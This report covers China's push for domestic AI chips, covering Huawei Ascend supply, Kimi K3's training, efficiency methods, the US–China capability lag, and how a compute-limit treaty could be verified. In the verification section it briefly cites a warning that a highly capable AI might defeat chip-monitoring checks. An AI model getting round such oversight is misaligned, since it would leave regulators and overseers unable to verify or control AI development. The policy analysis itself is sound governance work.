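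Labs can soften this by running small experiments, which don't need one huge cluster, on chips from Cambricon and other Chinese makers that would be hard to combine with Ascends in a single run. Beijing's rationing also helps. Several large companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, enough to do a K3-sized final run in about two months. The whole project would take those chips most of a year, so the companies would still have to use other chips for many of the experiments.

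Cunningham concludes that a Chinese lab could carry out a project of K3's size mostly on domestic hardware if it had 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s to itself for a large part of a year. The lower figure is about a sixth of the 950DTs that Huawei will make in 2026. China could supply that many chips to a few labs, but not to every company that wants to train a leading model. American labs will also be doing larger runs by then.

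### Has Chinese AI turned to efficiency?

According to a popular account, Chinese AI labs have learned to do more with less computing power since DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025. They have relied heavily on three methods.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time. Training LongCat would have taken 33 times as many operations if it had used all of its parameters for every token. This design saves only arithmetic, because the chips must still hold every expert in memory.

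Low-precision arithmetic stores each number with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory a model needs, and chips with the right circuits can do about twice as many calculations per second. Moonshot built its earlier Kimi K2 Thinking to run with 4-bit numbers. Using too few bits makes models less accurate.

Sparse attention reduces the computation needed to process long texts. A standard model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. With sparse attention, the model picks out the earlier tokens most likely to matter and ignores the rest. DeepSeek developed its own version, which Z.ai and others have adopted.

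Efficient software and models are central to Chinese AI research, but Chinese labs are also still scaling up training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If the estimate for K3 is right, Moonshot increased its training compute nearly sixfold in eight months.

The resulting models are not always much cheaper to use. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that K3 cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Efficiency has not ended the shortage of computing power, which led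 Moonshot to temporarily stop taking new subscribers in July, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*.

### Did the mandate make Chinese labs efficient?

Scarcity probably explains why Chinese labs pushed these methods so hard. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to a House committee in April, said Chinese labs had made efficiency central to their research "largely out of necessity." But not all of the methods came from scarcity. Google researchers built large mixture-of-experts language models years before DeepSeek existed. American labs and chipmakers are also developing 4-bit arithmetic, but they depend on it less.

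Chan attributes the shortage of computing power to US export controls, weaker and scarcer domestic chips, and a lack of money. The lack of money would have forced Chinese startups to economise even with unrestricted access to Nvidia chips. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

The mandate came too late to have caused the turn to efficiency. DeepSeek released V3, the mixture-of-experts model behind its breakthrough, in December 2024, almost a year before Beijing issued the guidance. Beijing's restrictions can only have worsened an existing chip shortage. They probably did in 2026, when Washington was willing to license H200s and Beijing kept most of them out. In January, executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu publicly blamed US export controls for their difficulties, but one analyst thought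 they were really lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips (Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026)).

Even if the mandate encourages further savings in computing power, they may not help China catch up. Chinese labs publish many of their models and methods, so American labs can adopt them. Suppose a new method halves the computing power needed for a given result. A lab with ten times as many chips as its rival still has ten times as much effective computing power after both adopt it. China's models improve, but the gap stays the same.

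Some methods favour Chinese hardware. Spreading a model's experts over hundreds of chips suits Huawei, which connects far more chips in one system than Nvidia does. Techniques that reduce the need for fast memory would ease Huawei's worst shortage, although Epoch AI points out that they would ease Nvidia's memory constraints as well. These advantages are probably small next to a training gap of eight to ten times per chip.

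### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models hadn't clearly fallen further behind American ones by the summer of 2026. They should have if weaker chips were holding China back badly. From 2023 to the end of 2025, they trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. In the spring of 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) then found that the Chinese model, from June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, which implies a lag of six months.

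Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in some areas and well behind in others, so a single lag figure would be misleading. It beat the leading American models in a test of website coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated its release as the end of the old estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lag. It did worse in government tests of hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. It also failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 software-hacking tasks, while the best American models succeeded in about 20.

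Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. On a benchmark where the best models score above 90%, models only a few points apart can differ greatly on hard problems.

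The estimated lag also depends on how the months are counted. Epoch AI found in May that since January the best openly published models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by four months, and by an average of 8 points on Epoch's index. The frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points takes about seven months.

The frontier has since sped up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That gain took less than seven months, but would have taken a year at the old rate. A seven-month lag would now mean a gap of about 15 points instead of 8, so China could fall further behind in capability even if its lag in months stayed the same. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*,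 warned in late November that the lag could grow to nine months.

Chinese labs may also have stayed close through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all described large distillation campaigns, and Anthropic attributed some to DeepSeek and other Chinese labs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the practice as a way for China to get around its shortage of computing power. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could also help explain why K3 did well on some tests and badly on others. Chan seems right that distillation explains only part of China's progress, because it can improve a model only so far and Chinese labs have published real innovations. But the more these labs rely on it, the less we can infer about their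 chips from a short lag, and American efforts to stop it could lengthen the lag even if Beijing's policy doesn't change.

This makes the lag a poor test of the mandate. Labs probably trained most of the models of early 2026 on Nvidia chips they already owned or rented abroad, which the mandate didn't affect. A steady lag could mean that the mandate did no harm, or that efficient methods, rented chips and distillation made up for the harm. If the lag grows in 2027, Washington's November rule on overseas data centres will be at least as plausible a cause as the mandate. A better test would be whether Chinese labs that do their initial training on Ascends fall behind those that still have Nvidia chips. Meituan's LongCat ranks below K3, which fits that pattern, but Meituan also used less than half as much computing power and has less experience of building leading models.

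## What would two separate chip industries mean for AI risk and cooperation?

Even if the mandate sets Chinese labs back for several years, it may eventually give China a supply of AI chips that no foreign government can withhold. That would change what Washington can offer or threaten, and how the two countries could verify an agreement to limit AI. It could also affect how hard they race and how much a war over Taiwan would hurt them. Two fully separate chip industries don't exist yet, so many claims about them rest on argument rather than evidence.

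### Leverage over China

A seller has leverage over a buyer who wants its product and can't replace it. Washington can keep selling chips to China, which keeps China dependent and vulnerable to a cutoff, or it can refuse to sell, which limits China's computing power. It can't fully do both, because once it stops selling, it can no longer threaten a cutoff.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, made the best-known case for selling American chips to China. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that about half of the world's AI researchers were in China and that it was a mistake not to have them build on American technology. Researchers who use CUDA also write tools for it, which gives companies elsewhere a reason to buy Nvidia chips. In May 2026, Huang said exports would let the rest of the world build on American technology and standards (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO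 Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). He has also argued that export controls backfired by encouraging China to develop its own hardware (Notebookcheck).

Huang had an obvious commercial interest, and one of his arguments weakens his case. Tom's Hardware reported that he said China's military would not rely on American chips because the supply could be "limited at any time." Beijing has the same worry about civilian data centres, so China's dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only as long as Beijing tolerates it.

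The case for denying China chips starts from the claim that computing power is America's only clear advantage. McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the US in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, so selling it chips would give that advantage away. He also answers Huang's point about standards. In late 2025 he knew of no large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated, and he argues that China can hardly spread its technology abroad while it is short of chips at home.

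Huawei's small output supports McGuire's argument for the next few years. Huang's claim about standards is harder to test. Chinese labs still prefer Nvidia chips after four years of export controls, which suggests that they are slow to move away from CUDA.

Threatening to withhold the H200 would now give Washington little leverage, because Beijing is already turning the chip away. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that China had ordered few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

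Washington could still offer Blackwell chips or relax its November rule on overseas data centres. It also has leverage further up the supply chain, because Huawei relies on foreign memory and SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines. The mandate therefore shifts China's dependence from finished chips to memory and lithography machines, at least until 2030. Beijing has leverage too, through rare earths. No public evidence suggests that Washington has traded chips for any limit on Chinese AI.

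### How could the two countries check an agreement?

Suppose they agreed that no one would do a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations without outside approval. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, it completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 H100s running for 100 days

Small-scale cheating wouldn't matter much, since 1,000 hidden H100s would need about eight years. But 29,000 H100e is only 1.5% of the roughly 2 million in China at the start of 2026, and outside estimates of that total are uncertain by far more than 1.5%. Inspectors would have to count from the inside, in roughly these steps:

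1. **Count chips at the factory.** Each country declares its output, and inspectors compare it with the silicon wafers and HBM stacks that the factories used. To hide finished chips, a factory would also have to hide the materials.
2. **Follow the chips to data centres.** Inspectors check serial numbers against a register and look for undeclared sites.
3. **Confirm where the chips are.** A chip answers a coded signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a millisecond proves that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away.
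4. **Check what the chips are doing.** The chips, or devices attached to them, keep secure records of their work, and inspectors rerun a sample to see whether the records are true. Inspectors could also cap the speed of connections between groups of chips, which would allow most inference but hamper large training runs.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, which would be hard to detect. Many of the technical checks aren't ready, although physical inspections could often replace them. The report also warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI couldn't defeat.

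*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the US and China each verify compliance using their own intelligence services, so neither would have to rely entirely on joint inspectors. It borrows a rule from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which each side monitored the other with satellites and other remote sensing, and neither was allowed to interfere with that monitoring. Arms control provides some evidence that rivals can accept such rules, but no one has tried them on AI chips.

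### What changes when Huawei supplies one side?

Outsiders would find Chinese chips harder to trace than foreign ones. Customs records help analysts track foreign chips, even smuggled ones. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A Chinese-made chip that goes into a Chinese data centre leaves no customs record because it never crosses a border.

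Estimates of China's AI chip output can be far off. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but Epoch later estimated that Huawei alone made 800,000. The 600,000-chip difference would be enough for at least six projects the size of Kimi K3. TSMC caused some of the confusion by illicitly making nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, which left McGuire unsure how many of Huawei's chips SMIC had made.

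Beijing could also hide the chips once it has them. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a 2025 analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank, Harithas expects China to keep its factories' capacity and defect rates secret. He suggests that it could disguise large clusters at aluminium smelters or near big dams, where heavy electricity use wouldn't stand out. This prediction isn't evidence of a hidden site, but it is plausible because 29,000 H100s, at about 1.5 kilowatts each including cooling, would need some 45 megawatts, while a large smelter uses several hundred. Epoch assessed Huawei's Horinger centre from satellite images, but Huawei had not hidden it.

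Washington would also lose control over the checks inside the chips. It can order Nvidia to add a location check, and senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Because Washington can't give Huawei orders, Beijing would have to agree to any checks in Huawei's chips. Each country would also need to test whether the other's chips sent accurate reports.

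If Beijing did agree to inspections, Chinese chips alone could be easier to count than China's current mix of Chinese and foreign chips. Huawei dominates domestic production and depends on SMIC, so inspectors could count most new chips at a few factories. Smuggled Nvidia chips have passed through many intermediaries, so their number is much less certain than that of Chinese-made chips. Inspectors would still have to find the older chips, but these would matter less each year as production grew.

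Separate industries would therefore make it harder to monitor China without its consent, but might make monitoring easier if China agreed to it. Monitoring would depend more on Beijing letting foreign inspectors into SMIC than on the design of the chips, and there is no evidence yet that Beijing would allow this.

### Would a slower China make the race safer?

Many people at AI companies now want to slow AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

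Such waits would be less risky for American labs if China slowed down. Chinese models were six to eight months behind in the spring and summer, so one wait would use up between a quarter and a half of the American lead. Two waits a year could use up all of it within one to two years if Chinese labs kept their pace, but they would probably slow down too, since they learn from American methods and train on the outputs of American models. Any delay the mandate causes would give American labs more time, but no one has measured how much.

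American leaders might not use that time to be cautious. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent has called the US lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The US was already ahead when they spoke, and both treated its lead as something to protect.

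There is better evidence that rivalry weakens safety rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that American technology lobbyists appear to have reversed a push for regulation by warning that strict rules would help China. The Chinese government also retreated from stricter proposals, amid discussion in China that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security. Both retreats came before the mandate, when Chinese labs relied mainly on Nvidia chips, so mistrust doesn't require separate industries. Separation could increase mistrust by leaving each side with less information about the other, but this is still an argument rather than an observed effect.

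A limit on training would also affect the two countries unequally. Moonshot's training run for K3 was probably about a quarter of the limit in the example above, and xAI's run for Grok 4 about five times the limit. If both countries signed, China would give up little at first, while American labs would have to stop their largest runs. The further China falls behind, the more the US would give up relative to China by signing.

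### Would self-reliance make a war over Taiwan more likely?

Factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the belief that this gives Taiwan a "silicon shield", meaning that China has held back from attacking partly because a war would interrupt its own chip supply. US export controls may be weakening the shield by cutting China off from the best Taiwanese chips. The mandate could weaken it further, because a war would disrupt Chinese data centres less if they ran on Huawei chips.

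The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip manufacturing. China would struggle to rebuild it without help from TSMC's engineers, so the war would mainly cut off everyone's supply of Taiwanese chips. China's own factories would suffer less disruption unless someone bombed them. American AI companies would lose most of their supply of new chips, while Chinese companies would keep much of their domestic supply.

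Epoch's October 2026 estimate suggests the opposite for the whole economy. Epoch used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to model how chip shortages would spread in a Taiwan crisis and a wider decoupling. It found China 2.7 times as exposed as the US to semiconductor supply shocks. The mandate can have reduced China's total exposure only slightly, because it replaces only the AI chips in state-funded data centres, and chips also go into phones, cars and machinery. The estimate comes from a model, though, and doesn't measure how much weight Chinese leaders would give to economic losses when deciding whether to go to war.

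The argument is stronger for AI alone, but a war would not quickly put China ahead. Judging by ChinaTalk's and Epoch's figures, the US had about 14 million H100e at the start of 2026, and it would keep most of them. Even if the US got no new chips, China would need more than ten years at its 2026 production rate to match that total. Huawei could be making far more by 2030, but by then the US total would probably be above 100 million.

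### Where diplomacy stands

The US and China agreed in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. They held the first session in September as part of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Former US officials said the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). That insight would become more valuable if American companies stopped selling AI chips to China.

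Later that month the two countries agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

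Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington issued its rule on overseas data centres. Trump said both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They made no breakthrough on chip controls or rare earths. Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. New chip restrictions evidently didn't stop the talks, but neither commitment limits training or requires anyone to count chips.

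On 16 October, Beijing proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Licensing could give Beijing records that would help with a future agreement, but it could also make Chinese companies slower to share technical details with foreign inspectors.

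On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Four days earlier, Trump had said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the future of their tariff truce.
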